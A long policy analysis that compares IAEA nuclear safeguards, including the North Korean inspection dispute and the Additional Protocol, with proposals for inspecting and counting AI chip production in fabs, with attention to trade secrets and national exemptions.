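The analysis also could not give the size of the hidden stock, because isotope ratios are the same in a gram of plutonium as in a kilogram. The volume of waste would be a better guide. Blix estimated that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so one significant quantity would leave about 1,600 cubic metres. A few kilograms of plutonium can be hidden in a space the size of a fist, but that much waste needs a proper store.

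### The request for a special inspection

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two places at Yongbyon that the agency suspected of holding waste. The officials ruled one out. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, under military control, which the North Koreans said had a single storey. The agency later saw satellite pictures, taken during construction, that showed a lower level that landscaping had since hidden. The shape of the lower level strongly suggested a waste store.

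Other pictures showed workers covering a separate site with earth that autumn, removing its road and planting trees and shrubs. The site's layout resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq, which the inspectors knew. The information came from a third party, which North Korea publicly identified as the United States.

The agency tried informal means first. At a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December, Blix asked to see both sites and take samples, relying on an earlier North Korean invitation to visit places that were not in the first report. The North Koreans did not refuse, but no visit followed. A senior IAEA mission went to Pyongyang in January 1993 and warned that, without an explanation, the agency could not rule out undeclared plutonium in "grams or kilograms". An inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in the country without settling the matter.

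On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the building and the buried site, together with operating and waste records. It was the agency's first request for a special inspection at an undeclared site. Blix relied on Article 73(b) of the safeguards agreement, which covers cases where a state's information is inadequate. If North Korea refused, only the agency's board could demand access.

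North Korea replied that both sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work. It objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from an enemy, and later argued that opening one military site would lead to demands to open others. This fear had some basis, because the two Koreas were still formally at war and inspectors would see places of interest to American planners.

Blix answered that a state could not exempt a site by calling it military, and he offered arrangements to protect genuine secrets. He also replied that the agency's own samples had raised the doubt before the satellite pictures came in, and that the pictures only helped it decide where to look. Because of the samples, the request was much harder to dismiss as an American pretext than one based on intelligence alone.

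The board met from 22 to 25 February and saw the pictures in closed session. Without a vote, it declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It blamed the demand for inspection and a joint American and South Korean military exercise. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, said the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and referred the case to the Security Council.

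The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May, calling on North Korea to comply but setting no penalty for refusing. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, the day before it would have taken effect, but kept refusing the special inspection. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993), inspectors could service their equipment that May, but in August North Korea let them do only part of their work on the seals and cameras. By then the agency was also losing track of the material North Korea had declared.

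The reactor's spent fuel might have helped settle the dispute. By measuring it, inspectors could have worked out how long it had been in the reactor, and so whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load. But North Korea unloaded the fuel in May and June 1994 without letting the agency set aside the rods it wanted to measure.

The United States and North Korea then negotiated directly and signed the *Agreed Framework* on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its existing reactor, two unfinished reactors, its fuel plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory. In exchange it would get other benefits and light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making bomb material. According to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency's inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze.

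The agreement postponed the question of past production. North Korea did not have to let the agency verify its first declaration until "a significant portion" of the new reactors was complete, before the delivery of their key nuclear parts. The project never reached that stage, so the declaration was still unverified in December 2002, when North Korea disabled the agency's seals and cameras, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). American negotiators had stopped known plutonium production for eight years, but in exchange they had left the 1992 discrepancy unresolved.

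### The chips that already exist

An agreement on AI chips would start with millions of them already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, propose in *How to Catch a GPU* that owners declare their chips when the agreement begins and that inspectors then search for any undeclared ones. They argue that this search has to happen only once if inspectors also track every new chip from the factory. However, a chip missed in that search could stay outside the system for the rest of its life.

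Their census uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers figures on AI chips and data centres.

| Owner | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed only to China | 1.12 million |
| Smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere | 3.36 million |
| Total | 20.2 million |

About 78 per cent of the chips therefore have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They give no calculation for this figure and elsewhere mention a range from hundreds of thousands to millions, so it is only a rough guess. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, a million would still be enough for more than 60,000 groups of 16, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

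Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had matched only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million to specific buildings. Its researchers worked from public sources and concentrated on the largest data centres, so governments with access to sales and shipping records should do better.

Errors in a chip census would probably matter less over time than errors in a plutonium inventory. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while accelerators break down and become outdated. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computation needed for dangerous AI to fall as algorithms improve, which would keep older chips useful for longer.

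### Reconstructing a fab's output

A census of owners will miss a chip that no seller recorded. To find out whether such chips exist, inspectors would need an independent estimate of how many each fab had made. Much of the evidence would resemble what South Africa supplied:

| Evidence in South Africa | Counterpart in a fab |
|---|---|
| Uranium feed records | Wafer starts, the number of wafers that entered production |
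| Enriched product records | Good dies shipped to packaging companies |
| Depleted uranium | Failed dies and scrapped wafers |
| Electricity use and plant availability | Machine logs, power use and purchases of gases and chemicals |
| Visits to closed plants | Checks on closed lines and on machines sold or in storage |

The tool inventory, a list of every production machine with its delivery date, gives an upper limit on what the fab could have made. Wafer starts narrow the estimate. Inspectors then need the yield, the share of dies that work:

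good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a fab reports 100,000 accelerator wafers over two years, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 60 per cent. It should have made 3.6 million good dies, and its sales records cover exactly that number. The inspectors confirm the wafer count, but many of the test results are missing. From the surviving results, they can say only that the yield was between 55 and 65 per cent. At 65 per cent the fab would have made 3.9 million good dies, so up to 300,000 might exist that appear in no sales record. Each percentage point of yield equals 60,000 dies.

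If the doubt came from random errors of about five points in each of eight quarterly figures, the errors would partly cancel. The typical error in the total would be about 1.8 points (5 ÷ √8), or some 106,000 dies. But a fab that wanted to hide dies would understate its yield every quarter, and those errors would add up. Inspectors who suspected cheating would have to allow for the full 300,000 dies.

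Yield also depends on what counts as a working die. Chip companies often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it as a slower product, so a die that failed the test for one accelerator may have gone into another. Inspectors would need the final total, the fab's test results for each die and the designer's rules for sorting the dies.

Memory shipments would help narrow the range. If each accelerator needs six HBM stacks and the memory companies shipped 22.2 million stacks for this model, assemblers could have finished at most 3.7 million accelerators. At most 100,000 of the possible extra dies could then be in working accelerators, unless the buyer had another source of HBM. The rest could still be in storage until the buyer gets more memory.

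### Evidence that a fab does not keep

Inspectors in North Korea worked with plutonium and waste that its officials had handed over, and nobody could alter the isotopes in them to fit the declared history. A fab leaves no comparable record of how many chips it has made. The good dies leave the building, scrap can go to a recycler, and the used gases and chemicals do not preserve a count. An engineer who opens a finished accelerator may be able to identify the process that made it, but cannot tell how many others came off the same line.

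Inspectors would therefore depend on documents and machines, as they largely did in South Africa, but they would have no process samples to check the documents against. A fab could falsify its wafer starts, yields and shipments so that the figures agreed. Its machine logs would be harder to change consistently, especially if the equipment makers held copies of the service data.

Old records are easy to lose, and the IAEA was fortunate that South Africa had kept so many more than the law required. Governments could avoid relying on luck by ordering fabs to preserve production and test data during negotiations. Fabs would have less reason to object to this than to inspections, because the data could stay on their premises until an agreement took effect.

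Chip production is easier to verify than a state nuclear programme in one way, because several companies hold records of the same product. TSMC's wafer counts, Nvidia's orders and SK Hynix's memory shipments are held by separate companies in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea, so a false declaration would hold up only if all three cooperated or made matching errors. This check is weaker for Huawei's chips when SMIC makes the dies and a Chinese company supplies the memory, because the Chinese government could require every company involved to give the same false figures.

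## The wider powers of the Additional Protocol, and their counterparts for chips

The IAEA needed more than its ordinary powers in both Iraq and North Korea. The Security Council gave it extra powers in Iraq, but North Korea refused a special inspection. Neither case gave the agency a method it could use every year in every country, including the great majority that had given no cause for suspicion. Its member governments did not agree on one until 1997.

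### Programme 93+2

IAEA staff began a review of safeguards in 1993 and planned to finish it in two years, hence the name Programme 93+2. They wanted proposals ready for the 1995 conference at which NPT members would decide whether to extend the treaty. Part 1 of the proposals contained the measures the agency could take under the comprehensive agreements already in force, and Part 2 contained those that needed new consent from each state.

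Inspectors could already look for material that a state had left out, as long as they kept to the places and records open to them. Part 1 therefore included:

- taking dust samples wherever inspectors already had access
- making more of the routine inspections unannounced
- asking states about closed plants and about how their national authorities keep accounts
- comparing declarations with published information
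- sending camera and sensor readings to the agency electronically

The board had already called on states, in February 1992, to report a new plant when they decided to build it, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Part 2 dealt with what Iraq had been free to hide, such as centrifuge workshops and the buildings next to a declared laboratory. The board let the agency go ahead with Part 1 in 1995, and in 1996 it set up Committee 24 to negotiate the rest. The committee did this work in 1996–97 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*). The board approved the result, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, and Australia became the first country to sign it that September.

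Chip production has a similar division between what a government can do without anyone's consent and what requires an agreement. A government can buy accelerators and open them, study customs records and satellite pictures, and make foundries subject to its laws attest to what they produce. It needs an agreement before its inspectors can enter a fab in another country or count the wafers there.

### What a state must report

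Each state signs its own version of a common text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*, also known as INFCIRC/540. Under Article 2, a state reports on its nuclear industry as well as its nuclear material. The main items are:

- a map of each nuclear site, with the use of every building on it
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if it involves no nuclear material
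- the scale of work at every place that makes the items listed in Annex I
- uranium mines, ore-processing plants and large stocks of ore concentrate
- exports of the equipment and materials listed in Annex II
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Annex I has fifteen entries, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges, building electromagnetic separators and constructing hot cells, the shielded rooms in which technicians handle highly radioactive material. Annex II closely follows the list that nuclear exporting countries use for their export controls. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force. After that, states update most of it every May and report exports every three months.

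The agency can also ask an importing state to confirm a delivery that an exporter has reported. If one country reports selling 500 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite to another and the buyer cannot account for it, inspectors can follow up before anyone has built anything with it.

These rules would have closed most of the gaps that Iraq used. Iraq would have had to map all of Tuwaitha, report the concentrate plant at Al Qaim and declare Al Furat, where it meant to produce centrifuges. It would still not have had to declare Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa, where it worked on the weapon itself, as long as they held no nuclear material, because the protocol covers research on the fuel cycle but not on bomb design.

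Even if Iraq had lied on the longer form too, an unreported centrifuge workshop would have been a breach in itself, which inspectors could have established without finding any uranium.

The board can amend both annexes on the advice of an expert group, and the change takes effect four months later for every state with a protocol. Chip negotiators would need a similar procedure, since a list of accelerators and production machines would go out of date within a few years. They might have trouble getting it, because states would have to accept future restrictions that no parliament has seen.

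### Where inspectors may go, and when

People often describe the Additional Protocol as a right to inspect anywhere at any time. It is much narrower than that. The protocol calls its visits "complementary access", and the rules depend on the type of place:

| Place | Grounds for a visit | If the state says it cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site, and declared mines, ore stocks and certain waste | Checking for undeclared material or activity; the agency needs no prior suspicion | The protocol provides no substitute |
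| Closed plants | Confirming that the plant is out of use | The protocol provides no substitute |
| Declared research sites, makers of Annex I items and importers of Annex II items | Resolving a question or an inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | Resolving a question or an inconsistency, at first only by taking environmental samples | The state must make the same effort, at a nearby place or by other means |

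The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice that states its reasons and what it intends to do. If inspectors are already on a site to inspect it or check its design, they can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may come along as long as they do not delay the inspectors.

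When the agency has a question, it must let the state answer before it asks for a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. It also may not routinely check every entry in a state's declaration.

The last two rows of the table allow substitutes because governments cannot always open private property on demand. In the United States, for example, the government has to apply for a warrant if the owner of a location refuses consent. The wording also gives an uncooperative state room to argue. The agency must then decide whether the substitute is good enough, and if it is not, the dispute goes to the board.

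Even the weakest right in the table can produce evidence. In 2019 and 2020, the IAEA used complementary access at three places that Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to an IAEA statement.

Short notice limits what a state can remove. In June 1991, Iraq kept inspectors waiting at the gate of a military camp for three days, which was long enough to drive away its calutron magnets. Two hours is too short to dismantle a row of centrifuges, although it may be enough to move a few drums.

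The agency chooses its visits partly by working out how each state could most quickly get a bomb's worth of material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current procedure. Analysts list every route open to the state, including those that use secret plants, and estimate how long each would take. To make the estimates consistent, experts from member states, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model undeclared plant with standard processing times. Routes that take two years or less count as near term, those that take two to five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term.

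Short routes and those with the most sensitive material get the most inspection effort, but the others still get some. The agency covers the secret steps mainly through complementary access and analysis in its own offices. It had applied the revised procedure to 45 states by June 2025.

### Environmental sampling

Handling uranium spreads tiny particles that settle on floors, pipes and clothing. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles, which can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent needs an explanation. Particles are hard to clean away completely, so a sample can reveal work that ended years earlier.

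The protocol lets inspectors take such samples at any specific place they name in the country. If the results do not settle the question there, inspectors can look around and use radiation detectors.

Article 9 goes further and provides for sampling air, water or soil across a wide area to look for traces of an unknown plant, even when no particular building is under suspicion. The agency may not ask for this until its board has approved the technique and the procedures, which the board has never done. The technique works better for finding reprocessing plants than centrifuge plants, because dissolving spent fuel releases radioactive krypton gas that travels a long way, while a well-run centrifuge plant releases very little. Finding a centrifuge plant would take a dense and expensive network of samplers.

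### Managed access

A government may ask the agency to manage a visit to keep weapon-related knowledge from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. Staff might cover equipment, switch off screens or keep inspectors to an agreed route. Under Article 7, these arrangements must not prevent inspectors from getting credible assurance that the place has no undeclared material or activity.

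The idea is older than the protocol. In the early 1980s, the countries with commercial centrifuge plants, or plans for them, worked out with the IAEA how inspectors could enter the halls where the centrifuges run. The owners closely guarded the design of the rotors, but the inspectors needed to know only that nobody had rearranged the machines to make high enriched uranium, which would show in the pipework outside the casings. They got access within two hours of asking, between four and twelve times a year depending on the size of the plant, along a route agreed beforehand.

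Firms need to prepare because there is no time to negotiate once inspectors arrive. Under the American regulation on *Subsidiary arrangements*, a firm can ask its government to agree managed-access procedures for its site with the IAEA in advance. A government team can also help firms identify beforehand what they must shield from view.

### How many states take part, and what it costs

According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force by 30 June 2025, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. Of the 144, 138 have comprehensive agreements. The other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose agreements cover only part of their nuclear activity. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, which would make 146 if nothing else changed. For 2025 the agency was still evaluating 63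 of the states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, so a state that accepts the wider powers does not quickly receive the broader conclusion.

The IAEA's exemption for small users was sensible, but it left a gap in inspections. Since the 1970s, states with little or no nuclear material have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most ordinary inspection rules. The original version also suspended the state's duty to send a first report and the agency's right to check anything there. The board changed the text in 2005, but in June 2025 thirteen states still had the old version, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them. Chip negotiators will be tempted to excuse countries that have no advanced fab. They could waive routine visits there, but they should keep the duty to report and the right to visit, because otherwise an operator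 could put a secret packaging plant in one of those countries.

The whole inspection system is fairly small. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Most of the field visits were ordinary inspections and design checks, and probably only a few per cent were complementary access. In 2023 inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International, equivalent to about 38 people on duty every day of the year.

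In recent years the agency has spent somewhat over €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, plus voluntary contributions. This covers the whole safeguards system, not just the protocol. The protocol can save money by replacing some routine inspections. When the agency applied its revised procedure for choosing visits, the average number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all the states concerned.

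An inspectorate for chips would have far fewer sites to cover than the IAEA but would probably need inspectors at them more often. If it kept five inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 30 fabs and packaging plants, it would have 150 people on site at any moment, about four times the IAEA's average field presence. Its total staff would have to be several times larger to cover three shifts, holidays and office work. Even so, a single leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion, more than the IAEA would spend on safeguards in a century at the present rate. Interruptions and the loss of secrets would burden fab owners more than the expense of inspections.

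### Published proposals for inspecting chip production

Writers on AI treaties have covered the use of chips in much more detail than their manufacture. An early survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, listed ten ways to detect secret AI training or data centres. One was to send inspectors into chip factories to count output and check that the chips followed agreed rules. Others, such as satellite images and customs data, needed no cooperation from the suspected country. The survey predates most of the detailed plans and is now mainly useful as a starting point.

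*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats knowing where the advanced chips are as the basis for most other checks, and monitoring production as one way to find out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on large groups of chips already in operation. It describes six layers of checks, which use security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. These layers would do little to expose a fab whose chips never reached a known data centre, although a whistleblower might reveal it.

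The most direct proposal is Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An international body would monitor plants that make AI chips or could make them. Monitoring would begin with logic dies and high-bandwidth memory and continue until the chips were installed in a monitored data centre. Members could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, which would not cover chipmaking machines. Neither chips nor chipmaking machines could go to countries outside the agreement.

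The reasoning is that chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, while a fab can keep producing them for many. A country could otherwise join, build up an industry with imported machines and then leave. Nuclear negotiators have had the same worry since North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993.

A separate article in the same draft provides for challenge inspections of places that members suspect. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, add the idea of neutral third parties that would verify how chips are made. The table compares these ideas with the powers in the Additional Protocol. Where the last column has "inferred", the chip version is extrapolated from the nuclear rule and does not come from any of these writers.

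| Additional Protocol | Chip counterpart | Source of the chip version |
|---|---|---|
| Map of every building on a site | Map of a fab's whole site, including linked buildings next door | Inferred |
| Reports from makers of Annex I items | Reports from makers of HBM and chip-making machines, and from packaging plants | Scher and colleagues propose monitoring HBM and packaging; the wider reporting duty is inferred |
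| Export reports that the importer can be asked to confirm | The same for lithography and other key machines | Scher and colleagues restrict the sales; two-sided reporting is inferred |
| Ten-year plans | Reports of new production lines from the decision to build | Inferred |
| Visits anywhere on a declared site | Visits to fabs that make accelerators or could | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and colleagues; the 24-hour and two-hour notice is inferred |
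| Visits to other places the agency names | Challenge inspections | Scher and colleagues |
| Environmental sampling at a named place | Examining wafers or dies taken from a named fab | Inferred |
| Wide-area sampling, never approved | Buying accelerators from many sellers and tracing who made them | Inferred |
| Managed access | Limits on what inspectors see, and neutral verifiers | Ilhan and colleagues for the verifiers; the limits are inferred |

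Inspectors would also need a way to choose which fabs to visit, and the IAEA's analysis of routes would apply quite well to chips. The quickest route to illicit accelerators would probably be a line that already runs a suitable process for phone processors. Its operator would need new masks (the patterned plates from which lithography machines print a design) and then about three months to process the first wafers. Building a new fab would take two years or more, even if the machines were already in a warehouse. Inspectors would therefore mostly visit known fabs with the right equipment and spend less effort looking for new buildings.

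Inspections at two hours' notice would achieve less in a fab than in an enrichment plant. Fabs move wafers in sealed plastic pods that usually hold 25 each. An unreported batch of 1,000 wafers, enough for about 60,000 dies of the H100's size, would fill 40 pods, which one lorry could take away. Some of the wafers would spoil, because certain steps must follow each other within hours, but the operator might accept that loss. The wafers would leave no dust on the floor from which inspectors could identify them. Inspectors would need the records of the overhead transport system, in a form that the operator could not rewrite during those two hours.

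### Trade secrets in a fab

A foundry protects both its own process and its customers' designs. An inspector could leak either to a rival company or a rival government, and for TSMC and SMIC those governments would be on opposite sides of the agreement. How managed access can help depends on the kind of secret.

Process recipes are the easiest to protect. Each of the hundreds of steps in making a wafer has its own settings for temperature, pressure, gases and exposure, but inspectors don't need these to count wafers and identify the product. Staff could cover the machines' control panels and give inspectors logs containing only each wafer's identity, the machine and the time. An expert could still learn a good deal from these logs, such as how many layers the fab prints with EUV light, so inspectors could analyse them on a computer that stays in the building and take away only the totals.

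Output, yield and customer lists are harder to protect, because inspectors need to see them to work out how many good dies a fab has made. Protection therefore has to come from rules about who may see the information and what happens to anyone who leaks it. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to keep a strict regime of this kind, with confidentiality terms in its staff's conditions of employment. A publicly traded company would want at least as much protection, since a trader could make a lot of money from an early look at its yields.

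A technique from cryptography could reduce how much production data the inspectors hold. For each batch, the fab combines the production record with a random number and computes a short code, called a hash, from them. Each day it gives the inspectors only the codes. Nobody can work back from a code to the record, but changing one digit of the record would produce a different code. Months later the inspectors pick some batches at random, and the fab has to show records that match the codes it gave them.

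The fab cannot change its past records after that, but it can still enter a false record on the day or leave a batch out, so someone has to count pods and look at wafers.

Customers' designs cause the most trouble. Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to make. About 60,000 wafers, in 2,400 pods, are in the building at any time. If 40 of the pods hold accelerator dies that the records describe as phone processors, inspectors who open 180 pods at random have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. The same calculation applies to containers of plutonium. But to recognise such a pod, inspectors have to see what is on the wafers, which the customer keeps secret.

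Inspectors could often tell AI chips from phone chips at a distance by the size of the dies. A wafer holds about 60 dies as large as the H100's or some 600 phone processors of around 100 square millimetres, a difference visible through a window. A designer can get around this by building an accelerator from several small dies, as AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, already does for ordinary engineering reasons. Its MI300X has eight computing dies of roughly 115 square millimetres each, which inspectors going by size would mistake for phone chips.

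For small dies, somebody has to read the design. A neutral laboratory could study each design's files once and decide whether the chip is an accelerator. Designers already give complete layouts to the foundry, so the laboratory would be one more reader. In the fab, an instrument could then photograph a die, compare it with the registered layout and show only whether they match.

Arms-control researchers call this kind of device an information barrier. In the 1990s the IAEA, Russia and the United States began developing such devices to confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. They had working prototypes, but no treaty has relied on one, partly because each side has to be sure the other has not tampered with the instrument. A fab owner would also worry that the device was storing the pictures.

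*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), from the Oxford group, addresses the related problem of how a buyer or government can be sure that nobody has tampered with a chip between its design and the finished product. It reviews the possible attacks, compares the known defences and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral verification bodies and methods of sharing data without exposing it would help to overcome the industry's secrecy.

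A certification scheme would need this kind of assurance, because a verification feature is worthless if someone has sabotaged it during manufacture. The assurance does not detect unreported production, since a chip can be exactly what its designer intended and still be missing from every register.

Grading the checks by importance can also let hidden output go undetected. If the strict checks apply only to lines that make accelerators, a cheat will make them on a line meant for other products. For this reason, the IAEA still puts some effort into the slower and less likely routes to a weapon, and chip inspectors would have to make occasional unpredictable visits to fabs in the lowest grade.

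Managed access worked in centrifuge halls because inspectors could check what they needed to without learning the owner's secrets. They could examine the pipes without learning about the rotors, and could tell from a dust sample how far the uranium had been enriched, but not how. In a fab, the chip design is both the secret and the evidence of what the fab is making. Somebody outside the company has to know the design, so managed access would depend on whom the company and its government would trust with it.

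Under the Additional Protocol, a state has three months to object to any inspector the agency proposes. Fab owners would probably insist on a similar veto, and few candidates would satisfy everyone. Most people who can read a modern die layout or judge a yield figure learned to do so at one of a handful of companies, all of which compete with the inspected fab or buy from it.

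## Which countries would accept inspection

Inspections bind only the states that accept them. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons open all their nuclear material to inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to show. This arrangement would not work for AI chips, because two of those five, the United States and China, are among the countries whose fabs inspectors would most need to see.

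### Voluntary offers

The NPT does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. In 1967, during the treaty negotiations, President Lyndon Johnson promised to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear facilities except those important to national security. He wanted to show that inspections would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage by raising their costs or exposing their trade secrets. In a letter that accompanies *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell called the offer "critical" to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. Powell was seeking support for a new agreement with the IAEA, so he had reason to exaggerate the offer's influence, but his account fits Japan's demand at the time of the offer for strict rules on disclosure.

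The resulting agreement took effect in 1980. The United States decides which of its plants are eligible, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. The other four nuclear powers made voluntary offers too, and China's came into force in 1989.

The IAEA spends little effort on these offers. Its conclusions for 2024 covered ten facilities across all five countries, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency. The IAEA found only that the material in them had stayed in peaceful use or had left inspection as the agreements allow. More visits would achieve little, because the NPT lets these states make weapons and a secret American enrichment plant would not break it. The official analysis attached to Powell's letter says that the United States will have undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that the IAEA "knows and accepts that this will be the case."

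### The American and Chinese protocols

Both countries also have an Additional Protocol, but the two texts have little in common.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2009 | March 2002 |
| What it reports | Most of what the model text asks for, including civilian sites, fuel-cycle research, equipment manufacture and trade | Nuclear trade with states that have no nuclear weapons, and fuel-cycle work done with them |
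| Visits by inspectors | Yes, at civilian locations | None |
| What is exempt | Anything of "direct national security significance", as the United States alone decides | Everything else |

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Additional Protocol*, the American protocol is nearly identical to the model, apart from the national security exemption. Congress then wrote the exemption into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, officials may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or open it to the IAEA. Another section forbids environmental sampling at particular places in the United States unless the government first meets certain conditions.

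China's protocol gives inspectors no physical access to any facility, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), and Russia's is similar. China had already promised in 1991 and 1993 to report its nuclear trade voluntarily, so the protocol mostly made an existing practice mandatory. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to bring a protocol into force. It could move quickly partly because it had no sites to prepare for visits.

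Neither the American nor the Chinese protocol is meant to catch its own country cheating. The American protocol is supposed to help the IAEA develop methods for use in countries without nuclear weapons. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, the United States was the first nuclear power to host a complementary access visit. China's trade reports can help inspectors check the buyer's side of a sale.

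Other governments have cited this inequality as a reason not to accept the Additional Protocol. Egypt refuses it until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region. Argentina and Brazil, which both have significant nuclear activities, had not begun negotiating an additional protocol when the James Martin Center last updated its list in October 2024. Some states argue that they already accept full inspection and that more would be an unnecessary burden.

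### Why the exemption does not carry over to chips

The exemption for nuclear-weapon states does limited damage because the NPT was written to stop new countries from getting nuclear weapons. An agreement on AI chips would aim to limit or track the computing power that anyone has, and the United States and China have the most. If they alone could choose which fabs to show, inspectors would check Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands thoroughly but learn little about the two countries best able to build a secret supply of chips.

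Even a narrow national security exemption could leave too many chips undeclared. A military fab that started 5,000 accelerator wafers a month, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 60 per cent, would make 180,000 working dies a month, or more than two million a year. There are an estimated 20 million accelerators in the world today. Under a rule like the American one, nobody outside the government would have to know about the fab's output.

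Negotiators could protect military secrets by exempting a chip's design, buyer and use from inspection, while letting inspectors count the wafers entering the building and the dies leaving it. A government that wanted to hide the size of its military computing would still object, because the number of chips is itself a military secret.

### Safeguards in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. The IAEA has already dealt with this problem. Taiwan joined the agency in 1957 as the Republic of China, according to Wikiwand's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Taiwan lost its membership after the UN gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, and the People's Republic joined the agency in 1984.

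Inspections in Taiwan continued throughout. They rest on agreements from 1969 and 1971, and the United States is a party to the second. Taiwan has also accepted the wider powers of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA chooses its words to avoid the question of Taiwan's legal status. In its 2025 report, it counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. It states in another footnote that the names in the report imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory.

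The United States did much of the nuclear enforcement. Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s and 1980s, until the United States made it stop in 1988. The United States could do this because Taiwan relied on it for reactor fuel and military protection. TSMC depends on American customers and technology, so the United States would have similar influence over a chip agreement.

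A chip inspectorate could copy the three-way agreement and the footnote. It would have a harder time getting them accepted, for several reasons:

- The nuclear agreements predate Beijing's membership of the IAEA. A new body would have to write its rules for Taiwan with China at the table.
- Taiwan has no vote at the IAEA. It would be accepting inspection of its most valuable industry by an organisation in which China could help to decide disputes.
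- Visits to a few reactors reveal little of commercial value, whereas a visit to a TSMC fab could help SMIC. Taiwan would surely refuse Chinese inspectors, and China might then refuse to rely on the results.

If these problems proved too hard, TSMC could accept inspection as a company, through a contract that the United States required its suppliers to sign. China would have less reason to object to a contract than to anything resembling a treaty with Taiwan, but it would also have less reason to trust the findings unless inspectors from countries outside the dispute did the counting. Governments sometimes leave Taiwan out even of agreements among friendly countries. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on secure supply chains for AI on 15 November 2026, and the list of participants in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*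 (2026) does not include Taiwan.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is among those who have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has backed a joint international laboratory for the last stage of work on highly capable AI. Such a laboratory would make the world safer only if nobody was doing the same work elsewhere, and somebody would have to check that. The best argument for the IAEA model in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), published by the legal website Lawfare, is that the IAEA is one of the few international bodies that inspect countries and report what they find.

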